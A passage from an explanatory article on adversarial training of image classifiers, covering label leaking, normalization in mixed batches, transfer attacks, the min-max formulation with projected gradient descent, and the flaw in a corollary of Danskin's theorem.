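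### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM instead, the network classified attacked images better than clean ones:

| Attack used in training and testing (ε on a 0 to 255 scale) | Clean (%) | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| One-step least likely | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

They called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to decide the sign of every pixel's change, so the perturbation contains information about that label. Because the transformation is simple and predictable, a network trained on it can learn to recognize the label from the perturbation. They defined a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image when it is attacked without that label.

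Label leaking disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. The MNIST network from 2014 also showed label leaking, but on at most 79 of 10,000 examples, at ε = 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leaking prevented.

As a remedy, Kurakin and colleagues recommended testing with one-step attacks that don't use the true label. Such attacks can instead use the label the network considers most likely, or steer the network towards a chosen wrong class. Only the second option worked well for training. After 90,000 updates, accuracy against FGSM at ε = 16 on a 0 to 255 scale was 72.2% for training against the least likely class and 72.5% for training against a random class. It was 40.0% for training with the predicted label and 36.7% without adversarial training.

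In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023), He, Li and colleagues gave direct evidence that a network can recover a label from a perturbation. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM until accuracy under PGD collapsed, then made FGSM images using random labels instead of the true ones. A normally trained network should predict the random label less than 10% of the time. The collapsed network predicted it more than 90% of the time when trained with ε = 16 on a 0 to 255 scale, and about 40% of the time with ε = 8. Removing one channel from the first layer of an ε = 8 network reduced its accuracy on ordinary FGSM images from 99.3% to 13.0% but changed its clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

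Label leaking cannot explain the 1.5% in the main experiment, because that network trained on an attack that did not use the true label. Researchers later traced the network's failure to gradient masking.

### Why training on iterative images failed

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative adversarial images, but this produced no robustness and significantly reduced clean accuracy. At ε = 16 on a 0 to 255 scale, an update with 20 attack steps on half the minibatch also takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that a network might have to be much larger to resist so many different perturbations.

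Kurakin et al. had some evidence that a network's size affects its robustness. In a separate experiment, they multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and trained two networks at each width, one with one-step adversarial images and one without. They measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, because wider networks were also more accurate on clean images. By this measure, the network in the main experiment scores 0.95 under the one-step attack at ε = 16 and 0.02 under the iterative least-likely-class attack.

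For adversarially trained networks, the ratio rose steadily with width and approached 1 under one-step attacks at double width. It generally rose under iterative attacks too, but never came close to 1. Without adversarial training, the ratio was highest at an intermediate width. None of these networks was trained on images from iterative attacks, so the experiment gives little evidence on whether greater width would have made such training work.

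Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, pointed instead to where the attack starts. The basic iterative method starts at the clean image, while PGD usually starts at a random point in the ball, which makes the attack stronger. They trained Inception v3 on a mixture of clean and PGD images. A random start was evidently not enough, since the network reached only 3.9% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack (ε up to 16 on a 0 to 255 scale), compared with 1.5% for the 2016 network.

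Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found a larger effect from the mixture itself. They trained ResNet-152, another deep convolutional network, on ImageNet against PGD with 30 steps and ε = 16 on a 0 to 255 scale. Their attacks steered each image towards a random wrong class, and they tested the networks with up to 2,000 steps:

| Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | 10 attack steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
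|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial, shared normalization | 78.0 | 56.2 | 35.6 | 20.9 |
| Adversarial only | 62.3 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| Clean and adversarial, separate normalization | 64.4 | 51.8 | 40.9 | 38.3 |

Dropping the clean images raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack by 18.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 15.7. Under a 10-step attack, the mixture with shared normalization would have ranked first. Kurakin and colleagues had seen no such gain when they made all 32 images in a minibatch adversarial, but they had trained and tested with single-step attacks.

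Training on the mixture also required far more attack steps. With 5 steps instead of 30, the network trained on the mixture had 0.0% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack, while the one trained only on adversarial images still reached 35.9%. Both were ResNet-152, so size cannot explain the difference. Mixing clean images into the batches seems a better explanation of the 2016 failure than size, although Xie and Yuille did not rerun the original experiment. However, they found that the mixture with shared normalization did stay robust at ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale. Greater depth also helped, but only by a few points. Later researchers have trained much more robust ImageNet networks with PGD.

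### Does each kind of image need its own normalization?

Xie and Yuille attributed the mixture's failure to batch normalization. They argued that clean and adversarial images come from different distributions, so one mean and standard deviation cannot describe both. In the network with separate normalization, each layer kept one set of statistics for clean images and another for adversarial ones, but the convolutional filters were shared. The network behaved almost like two specialized networks, depending on which set it used. It reached 38.3% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack with the adversarial set and 79.3% on clean images with the clean set. The user has to choose between the sets without knowing in advance whether an image is adversarial.

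Later experiments confirmed that clean and adversarial images need some separate normalization parameters, but cast doubt on whether they need separate statistics. A separate normalization layer has its own scale γ and offset β as well as its own statistics μ and σ. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) separated only γ and β in an ImageNet network trained with ε = 4 on a 0 to 255 scale. This network matched the robust accuracy of one with fully separate normalization layers, which was above 34%.

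Rebuffi and colleagues also tried types of normalization that compute statistics from each image alone, so that clean and adversarial images don't affect each other's statistics. If shared statistics were the problem, this should have solved it, but robust accuracy still fell to almost zero by the end of training unless clean and adversarial images had separate γ and β. Xie and Yuille had reported 39.0% for one such type, group normalization, under the 2,000-step attack. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their stronger attack, which counts any wrong class as a success.

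Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, separated the two components in a CIFAR-10 network and tested each version with AutoAttack:

| What clean and adversarial images share | Accuracy (%) at ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale | Accuracy (%) at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics, scale and offset | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Statistics only | 44.6 | 23.4 |
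| Scale and offset only | 43.0 | 10.6 |
| Neither | 46.2 | 23.1 |

At ε = 8, separating either component recovers most of the robustness, so the statistics have some effect. At ε = 16, the scale and offset matter much more. Zhang and colleagues also found that Xie and Yuille exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of image, because they computed the two sets of statistics with different scales and offsets. With the same scale and offset, the statistics were nearly identical.

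They proposed that the mixture gives the network two conflicting tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, and that separate parameters relieve the conflict. To support this, they kept all normalization shared and added a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and adversarial versions of an image. The conflict remained, but the balance shifted toward robustness. Accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 16 rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 68.9%.

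### Transfer between ImageNet networks

Kurakin and colleagues also tested transfer attacks between four ordinary networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random initializations, a third with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. They made adversarial versions of 1,000 images on one network and tried them on the others. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial images that the target network misclassified, counting only images that the source network classified correctly when clean and misclassified after the attack.

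| Attack, with ε = 16 on a 0 to 255 scale | Error of source network on all attacked images (%) | Transfer rate (%) | Error of target network on all attacked images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70 | 47–59 | 45–55 |
| Basic iterative | 73–79 | 30–46 | 40–51 |
| Iterative least likely | 99–100 | 9–15 | 27–35 |

The attacks that worked best on the source network transferred least. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit the parameters of the network they are computed on. Part of the gap may also come from counting only images that fooled the source network. FGSM fools that network on fewer images, and these may be the easiest to misclassify on any network. When all 1,000 images count, FGSM is only slightly ahead of the basic iterative method. The least-likely-class attack is still far behind, perhaps because it has to reach one specific class.

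Later work found that the weakness depends on how the attacker iterates. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), the success of plain iterative attacks on other networks gradually fell as the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, but it stayed high when each step also used the accumulated direction of earlier steps. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) reports that even the plain method transfers better than FGSM if it takes enough steps. Iterative attacks have since become the norm in transfer tests. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, uses 10 steps for attacks that accept any wrong class and 300 for attacks that aim for a specific one.

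Kurakin and colleagues had concluded that poor transfer gives indirect protection against black-box attackers, even though adversarial training did little against iterative attacks directly. But their transfer tests did not include an adversarially trained target. In 2018, Kannan and colleagues attacked one, an Inception v3 trained on one-step adversarial images from several networks. They used iterative adversarial images computed on a network trained against a multi-step attack, which reduced the target's accuracy to 47.1%, compared with 66.6% under earlier black-box attacks.

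## The min-max formulation and projected gradient descent, 2017

By 2017, training on one-step adversarial images had produced networks that resisted one-step attacks but failed under iterative ones. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) first defined the loss that a robust network should minimize. They then argued that projected gradient descent (PGD) comes close to computing this loss, and trained networks against PGD.

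### Minimizing the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on the data. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change each image first:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

𝒟 is the distribution that the images and labels come from, and 𝔼 is the average over it. 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations, usually the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. The inner maximization, in the brackets, is the attack, which searches for the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of one image can cause. The outer minimization is the training, which looks for parameters that make the average of these worst-case losses small. In practice, training averages over a finite set of images because 𝒟 itself is unknown.

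The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different perturbation for every image. It is also inside the minimization, so the attacker chooses after seeing the model's parameters. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial with code, describes this order as the attacker moving second.

The solution depends on whether the trainer or the attacker moves first. Suppose there are three networks and two perturbations. Network A has a loss of 0.1 under the first perturbation and 3 under the second, network B has a loss of 3 under the first and 0.1 under the second, and network C has a loss of 0.6 under both. The solution to the min-max problem, in which the trainer moves first, is C, because its worst-case loss is 0.6 and the others' is 3. If the attacker moved first, the trainer could respond with A or B and get a loss of 0.1. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization*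 (Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses this reversed order to describe data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training images before the network learns from them.

### Earlier attacks as approximations of the inner maximum

Any allowed perturbation gives a loss no higher than the inner maximum, so every attack approximates that maximum from below. Ordinary training uses no perturbation (δ = 0), while FGSM uses the one that maximizes a linear approximation of the loss. Madry et al. note that this is often good enough for deep networks when ε is small, because the loss is then close to linear throughout the ε-ball.

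In the min-max formulation, the 2014 mixture averages two approximations of the inner maximum, one with no step and one with a single step. If FGSM raises the loss, including the clean half makes the average lower than the FGSM loss alone. The least-likely-class attack used on ImageNet in 2016 approximates the maximum less directly, because it lowers the loss on a chosen wrong label and raises the loss on the correct label only as a result.

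Iterative attacks usually get closer to the maximum loss than single-step attacks because they compute a new gradient after each small step. Mądry and colleagues describe training against several attacks at once as an even more exhaustive approximation. If the trainer runs several attacks on each image and keeps the perturbation with the highest loss, that loss is at least as high as the best single attack would produce. Averaging the attacks or picking one at random does not ensure this. The attacks also have to target the network being trained. A perturbation computed on another network is chosen to raise that network's loss, and Mądry and colleagues report that PGD reliably fools networks trained on such transferred images.

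Searching for a bad perturbation is only one way to treat the inner problem. The tutorial lists two others:

- Exact combinatorial optimization finds the true maximum. For training, it would mean solving an integer program with as many variables as the network has hidden units, for every image in every pass through the data. The tutorial rules this out as impractical.
- Convex relaxation replaces the problem with an easier one whose maximum is at least as high. This gives a provable upper bound on the loss, and a trainer can minimize that bound instead.

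In the tutorial's comparison, however, networks trained on the perturbations that search finds do better than networks trained on the provable bounds, both on clean images and under the best attacks available.

### Precursors

Mądry and colleagues trace min-max problems of this kind to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published a paper in 1945 on decision rules that minimize the maximum risk. In Wald's setting, the statistician doesn't know which state of the world produced the data, so he picks the rule with the lowest worst-case expected loss.

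Robust optimization applies the same idea to problems with uncertain data. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, explain that the best solution for the measured values can be poor, or even violate the constraints, if the true values differ slightly. Robust optimization therefore assigns each piece of data an uncertainty set of all the values it might really have, and looks for the solution with the lowest worst-case loss. In adversarial training, the uncertainty set is the ball around an image.

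Shaham and colleagues also recall a link to regularization. In least-squares regression, suppose an adversary may change each column of the data matrix A by a vector of length at most λ. For coefficients w and targets b, the worst case is

$$\max_{\Delta A} \|(A+\Delta A)w - b\|_2 = \|Aw-b\|_2 + \lambda\|w\|_1$$

A robust fit is then the same as a fit with an L1 penalty. In the 2014 logistic regression, the L1 norm appeared inside the loss function instead.

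Two groups applied the min-max objective to deep networks in November 2015. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, trained a network to minimize the sum of its worst-case losses over perturbations of bounded length. They approximated the inner maximum by linearizing the network's output, and their solution for the ℓ∞ ball is FGSM. Shaham and colleagues stated the same objective with general uncertainty sets. They called the exact inner maximum intractable in general and replaced it with a single ascent step. They mentioned projected gradient descent, but as a way to maximize the linear approximation over sets where that maximum has no simple formula.

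Shaham and colleagues tested their method against transferred attacks, using 1,203 adversarial MNIST digits that were generated by attacking an ordinary network and all fooled it. After training with an ℓ∞ uncertainty set, the network classified 79.96% of them correctly, and its clean accuracy rose from 99.09% to 99.33%. They also attacked the trained networks directly, but only with FGSM.

Madry and colleagues argued that testing with FGSM alone is unreliable. They pointed to the 70% accuracy that Shaham and colleagues reported at ε = 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier then gives the same answer for every image, and with ten classes of roughly equal size, that answer is right about a tenth of the time. The other 60 points of the reported accuracy therefore reflect the weakness of the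 attack.

Both the min-max objective and the iterative attack existed before 2017, and Mądry and colleagues credit the attack to Kurakin and colleagues. Mądry's group added a study of the inner maximization problem, which suggested that projected gradient descent (PGD) solves it well enough, and they trained and tested with many-step attacks. They also trained larger networks, because small ones failed to learn anything useful when trained against PGD.

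### What a small worst-case loss guarantees

If the inner maximum of the cross-entropy loss for an image is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the probability on the correct label is above one half for every perturbation in 𝒮. No other label can then have a higher probability, so no attack within 𝒮, including those not yet invented, can change the prediction.

A small average gives a weaker guarantee. Every image that an attacker can get misclassified has an inner maximum of at least ln 2, and no loss is negative, so

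$$\text{share of images that can be misclassified} \;\le\; \frac{\rho(\theta)}{\ln 2}$$

If ρ is 0.07, an attacker can succeed on at most about 10% of images, so robust accuracy is at least about 90%. If ρ is above 0.69, the bound is uninformative. The guarantee covers only perturbations in 𝒮, which can exclude even a small rotation of the image. If ρ is averaged over the training images, the guarantee applies only to those images, which may be easier for the network than new ones.

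PGD does not supply ρ. For each image, its result is the lowest of three quantities:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{PGD}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; U(\theta, x, y)$$

U is an upper bound on the maximum loss, such as the one from convex relaxation. If U is below ln 2, no allowed perturbation can make the model misclassify the image. If the loss on the PGD image is 0.05, the true maximum could still be 3, because PGD may have reached a lower local maximum. Training can widen the gap between the PGD loss and the true maximum if it leads to gradient masking.

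Exact methods can measure how much PGD misses on small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) used a solver that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. On every MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifier the paper examined, the solver found adversarial examples for all the images on which PGD had succeeded and for some on which it had failed.

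### Projected gradient descent step by step

Two pixels of one image, with brightness 0.4 and 0.9 on a 0 to 1 scale, can illustrate the attack. Let ε be 0.3 and the step size α be 0.1.

1. **Random start.** The attacker adds a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel and clips the result to the valid range. If he draws 0.25 and 0.05, the pixels become 0.65 and 0.95.
2. **Signed step.** He computes the input gradient at the current image and moves each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. If both slopes are positive, the pixels become 0.75 and 1.05.
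3. **Projection.** He returns each pixel to the ball. The ball allows values from 0.1 to 0.7 for the darker pixel, which goes back to 0.7. It allows values from 0.6 to 1.2 for the brighter one, which stays at 1.05.
4. **Clipping to valid pixels.** No pixel can be brighter than 1, so the second one goes back to 1.
5. **Repetition.** He returns to the signed step until he has taken the planned number of steps, then uses the last image.

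As a formula, each round is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

where Π moves an image to the nearest allowed one. For the ℓ∞ ball and the valid pixel range, this means clipping each pixel separately. The formula printed in the 2017 paper has the gradient at x, the clean image, but an iterative attack needs it at x_t. The method is a "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

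Torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, performs the operations in this order. The tutorial's code doesn't clip pixels to the valid range, so its attacked digits can contain pixels darker than black. Its attacker is therefore slightly stronger than one limited to valid images.

Without the random start, the procedure is the basic iterative method of 2016, and a single step of size ε from the clean image is FGSM. Mądry and colleagues use the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose, since k steps of size α can move a pixel by at most kα. For CIFAR-10 training, they took 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale, so a pixel could move up to 14, nearly the ball's full width of 16.

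The random start guards against gradient masking. According to the tutorial, a network could learn to flatten the loss only at the clean image if every attack began there. An attacker can also run PGD several times from different starts and keep the result with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues did this in some of their tests but not in training, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

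Training with 7 attack steps takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each attack step takes about as much as a parameter update.

### A one-dimensional example

The advantage of small steps shows up even when the perturbation is a single number δ between −1 and 1. Let the loss be

$$L(\delta) = 1 + \delta - 1.2\,\delta^2$$

The slope is 1 − 2.4δ, so the loss rises until δ is about 0.417 and then falls. (The function is negative at the left end, which cross-entropy never is, but adding a constant would fix this without changing any step of the attack.)

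| Search from δ = 0 | Where δ goes | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1.000 |
| FGSM, one step of 1 | 1 | 0.800 |
| Two steps of 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5 | 1.200 |
| Four steps of 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.208 |
| True maximum | 0.417 | 1.208 |

The loss has a slope of 1 at the clean input, and FGSM's linear approximation gives a loss of 2 at the edge of the allowed range. The actual loss there is 0.8, which is lower than the clean loss. For this input, the FGSM perturbation is therefore a worse approximation of the inner maximum than no perturbation.

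With steps of 0.25, the attacker measures the slope again at δ = 0.25, where it is 0.4, and moves on to 0.5. The slope there is −0.2, so a third step would take him back to 0.25, and he would keep alternating between the two points. Signed steps don't shrink near a peak, so the step size limits how closely he can approach it. Goldstein, Ni and colleagues (2019) criticized iterative attacks without restarts for their sensitivity to this choice. They drew the step size at random and reported better results than standard PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same amount of computation.

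This curve has only one peak, so small steps lead there from any starting point. The loss of a deep network can have many peaks within the ball, and the starting point determines which one PGD climbs.

### What 100,000 restarts found

The inner problem looks intractable in theory. Razaviyayn and colleagues point out that finding the global solution of a non-convex min-max problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Mądry and colleagues tested whether the problem is easier for the networks people train in practice. They used PGD to explore the loss around MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, on both ordinary networks and networks trained against PGD.

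Madry et al. first ran PGD 20 times per image, each time from a random point in the ball. The loss rose in a similar way on every run and soon levelled off. The final losses were close together, especially on CIFAR-10, and much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

Twenty runs could easily miss a rare high peak, so Madry et al. also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for five images from each dataset, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The final losses again fell in a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. If a run had a one in 30,000 chance of reaching a much higher loss, 100,000 runs would all miss it only about 4% of the time, so the chance for these ten images is probably smaller than one in 30,000.

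The runs ended at distinct peaks of similar height. To check whether they had all reached the same peak, Mądry and colleagues measured the distances and angles between the endpoints. The distances were about what one would expect between two random points in the ball, and the angles were close to 90 degrees, as they are for random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Along the straight line between two endpoints, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

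Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image. FGSM could not have found these, since it always moves with that gradient. The correlation between the perturbations and the clean gradient weakened as ε grew, which fits the observation that FGSM approximates PGD well only when ε is small.

The tutorial gives a small independent check on the levelling off. Its MNIST network, trained against PGD with ε = 0.1 on a 0 to 1 scale, had an error of 2.83% under 20 steps of PGD and 2.86% under 40.

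A loss curve that levels off shows that PGD has stopped making progress, but not how robust the network is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the path of a 20-step PGD attack on 3,000 correctly classified images of clothing for each of several networks. Two had trained against PGD, one with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2 on a 0 to 1 scale. Their average loss curves looked alike, but their robust accuracies differed substantially. The number of steps until the first wrong answer distinguished the two networks better.

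### PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues drew a broad conclusion from the restarts. A first-order attack is one that uses only the loss and its gradients. The argument runs as follows:

1. PGD reaches peaks of similar height from almost any start, although the peaks are far apart.
2. Another first-order attack has the same kind of information, so it should not find much higher peaks either.
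3. A network with a low loss at the peaks PGD finds should therefore resist every first-order attack.
4. Nearly all optimization in machine learning is first-order, so this class includes the attacks that people can carry out in practice.

Madry et al. stated the second step as a conjecture. As further evidence, they reported that networks trained against PGD also resisted a range of other attacks. They expected even better resistance to transfer attacks, because an attacker without access to the network has less information.

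Mądry and colleagues compared their limit on the attacker to the one used in cryptography. Someone with unlimited time can break most ciphers by trying every key, so cryptographers promise security only against attackers whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the key length. Similarly, a network might have adversarial examples that no practical search would find. Mądry and colleagues limited the attacker's optimization method instead of computing time, because too little is known about how hard many machine learning problems are.

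A cryptographer's attacker may use any algorithm that is fast enough. A first-order attacker has no time limit but must use gradients, so even a quick attack that searches in another way is outside the class. Cryptographers also often prove that breaking a cipher would require solving a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, whereas the evidence for PGD is that many searches of one kind found nothing better.

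Mądry and colleagues wrote that these ideas could lead to models with "guaranteed robustness". Solving the true min-max problem would provide such a guarantee, but PGD provides one only if the conjecture is true, and then only against first-order attackers. In their introduction, they first called PGD their "optimal" first-order adversary, then changed "optimal" to "reliable" in a later version but kept the conjecture.

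### Gaps in the argument

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated peaks with a much higher loss might exist. Random restarts are poor at ruling them out, because even a wide region can fill very little of a high-dimensional ball. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a region that covers 90% of each pixel's allowed range fills only 0.9 to the power 784 of the ball, or about 10⁻³⁶. PGD can still reach a peak inside such a region if the surrounding slopes lead there. If they don't, 100,000 restarts will almost certainly miss it. A first-order attacker would probably miss it too, so such a peak does not refute the conjecture. But it would break the guarantee, and an attacker with another method might find it.

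The conjecture also depends on which loss the attacker maximizes, because a higher cross-entropy does not always bring the attacker closer to a wrong answer. For example, one perturbation might leave a probability of 0.35 on the correct label and spread the rest evenly over nine others, for a loss of 1.05. The network still answers correctly. Another might leave 0.40 on the correct label and put 0.50 on a single wrong one, which causes an error with a loss of only 0.92. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation over the second, even though only the second causes an error.

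Huang and colleagues had already seen a similar effect on MNIST in 2015. When they limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, moving an image towards its nearest class boundary reduced accuracy slightly but consistently more than moving it to increase the loss. They still used the loss-based method in training because the boundary method needs a gradient for every class.

Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, changed the attacker's objective for a similar reason. The loss that matters is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The usual training losses are upper bounds on it, up to a constant factor, and raising an upper bound need not raise the 0/1 loss. Mianjy and Arora instead have PGD maximize a lower bound, which raises the 0/1 loss once the bound is high enough. With this change, they proved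 that the PGD attack converges for two-layer networks. Their result for the whole training procedure also assumes that a linear boundary can separate the classes, a far simpler setting than CIFAR-10.

The conjecture does not cover attackers who do not use gradients. Mądry and colleagues treated them as weaker because they learn only the network's output at the points they try. But a search that compares distant points can cross a flat region where PGD has no gradient to follow. The conjecture also does not cover the exact solver in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, which has more information than PGD because it uses the full structure of the network.

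Uesato and colleagues tested this gap in 2018 with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points. On adversarially trained networks, SPSA and PGD found about equally harmful perturbations for almost every image, and SPSA did significantly better on only a few. This makes it less likely that the networks resisted PGD only because their gradients were uninformative. But SPSA also searches by climbing the loss, so its agreement with PGD is little evidence about peaks that can't be reached by going uphill from a typical starting point.

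## Whether the training step lowers the worst-case loss

Finding the worst perturbation is only half of the min-max problem. Training must also change the parameters so that the worst case becomes less bad. As in the 2014 procedure, each update holds the attacked image fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step in θ, but PGD now finds the perturbation, and the loss on the clean image is no longer included. For one image with perturbation δ̄, the update is

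$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\bar\delta, y)$$

If η is small, this lowers the loss on the attacked image. But once θ has changed, another perturbation may be worse than δ̄.

### Danskin's theorem

The worst-case loss on one image, φ(θ), is the maximum of L(θ, x+δ, y) over all allowed δ. The loss at any fixed allowed perturbation therefore never exceeds φ. If δ̄ is a maximizer at the current parameters θ, its loss equals φ there. Two smooth curves that touch without crossing have the same slope where they touch, so if φ is smooth at θ, its gradient is the gradient of the loss at δ̄. The attacker's reaction to a small training step then has no first-order effect on the worst-case loss.

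However, the maximum of several smooth functions can have kinks. For example, |θ| is the larger of θ and −θ, and it has a kink at zero. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s covers this case. It requires a closed and bounded set of perturbations 𝒮, such as the ε-ball, and a loss whose gradient in θ varies continuously with θ and δ. The worst-case loss then has a slope in every direction h:

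$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \lim_{t\to 0^+} \frac{\varphi(\theta+th)-\varphi(\theta)}{t} = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Here 𝒮*(θ) contains every perturbation that attains the maximum. When the parameters move in direction h, each of these perturbations has a loss that changes at its own rate, and the worst-case loss changes at the largest of those rates. If there is only one maximizer, φ has an ordinary gradient, which is the one that training uses.

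### The disputed corollary

Mądry and colleagues drew a corollary that covers ties as well. Let g be the gradient of the loss at any one maximizer. They claimed that if g is not zero, −g is a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers φ. Their proof puts h = g into Danskin's formula. The maximum is at least as large as the term for the chosen maximizer, so

$$\varphi'(\theta; g) \ge g\cdot g = \|g\|^2 > 0$$

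The worst-case loss therefore rises along g, and they inferred that it falls along −g.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this inference is wrong. The slope in Danskin's theorem is one-sided, and at a kink a function can rise in both directions. Cevher, a co-author of the paper, gives an example in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023). The model has one parameter θ and the loss θδ, where δ lies between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1. A gradient descent step of size η then moves θ to −η and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to η.

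No step could have lowered the loss there, since zero is the minimum of |θ|. With two parameters, the update can raise the worst-case loss even when another direction would lower it. Suppose perturbations A and B tie for the highest loss, with parameter gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), and that both losses are linear nearby. A step against A's gradient changes the parameters by −η and −2η, so B's loss changes by −η·1 + (−2η)·(−2) = 3η.

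| Step | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss | Change in worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against A's gradient (1, 2) | −5η | +3η | +3η |
| Against the average (1, 0) | −η | −η | −η |

Reducing η makes the increase smaller but does not remove it. A step along −g lowers the worst-case loss only if the gradient at every tied maximizer has a positive inner product with g. Here the inner product is 1 − 4 = −3.

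The same proof would be valid if the inner problem were a minimization, as it is in *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), which studies adversarial inputs alongside poisoned models. The slope along −g is then the smallest of the tied slopes, so it is at most −‖g‖², and a single gradient gives a descent direction.

### Combining several adversarial examples

Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi takes a finite set of adversarial examples and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The steepest descent direction is opposite to the shortest such combination. With weight α on A and 1 − α on B, the combination is (1, 4α − 2), which is shortest at α = 1/2. If the shortest combination is zero, as it is for |θ|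 at θ = 0, no direction lowers the worst-case loss to first order. DDi requires more computation than the usual update because it needs several attacks and several parameter gradients.

On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports this early gain for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization. PGD did better on networks with batch normalization and ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory cannot explain this.

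Batch normalization may be part of the explanation. In *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization*, Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner traced the instability of adversarial training mainly to a non-smooth loss landscape and to shifts in the distribution of the network's internal values. They found that batch normalization reduces both problems and improves clean and robust accuracy across the defences, datasets and models they tried. Making the network easier to train may help more than finding a better direction for each step. But this doesn't explain why PGD's direction works as well as it does.

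### How often ties matter

Exact ties are rare in the sense that the parameters at which φ has a kink have measure zero, so a randomly chosen network would almost never be at one. Wherever φ is differentiable, the loss gradient at any maximizer is the gradient of φ.

But training moves the parameters towards ties, rather than choosing parameters at random, because it lowers the highest loss until another is equally high. In logistic regression, for example, perturbations tie only when some weight is zero, and the term ε‖w‖₁ in the worst-case loss pushes weights towards zero.

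A step of finite size can raise the worst-case loss even when the losses at A and B are only nearly tied. If B's loss starts 0.03 below A's, a step against A's gradient does this whenever η is above 0.01. Such near-ties are common. The PGD runs by Mądry and colleagues ended at distinct local maxima with similar losses, and *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* shows the same pattern.

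A step that raises the worst-case loss need not spoil training. After the step against A's gradient, B has the higher loss. If the next attack finds B, the step against (1, −2) brings the parameters to (−2η, 0), and both losses are 2η below where they started. Two steps against the average gradient would have reached the same point. A single minibatch update can do the same averaging if two images have similar pairs of gradients and PGD finds A for one and B for the other.

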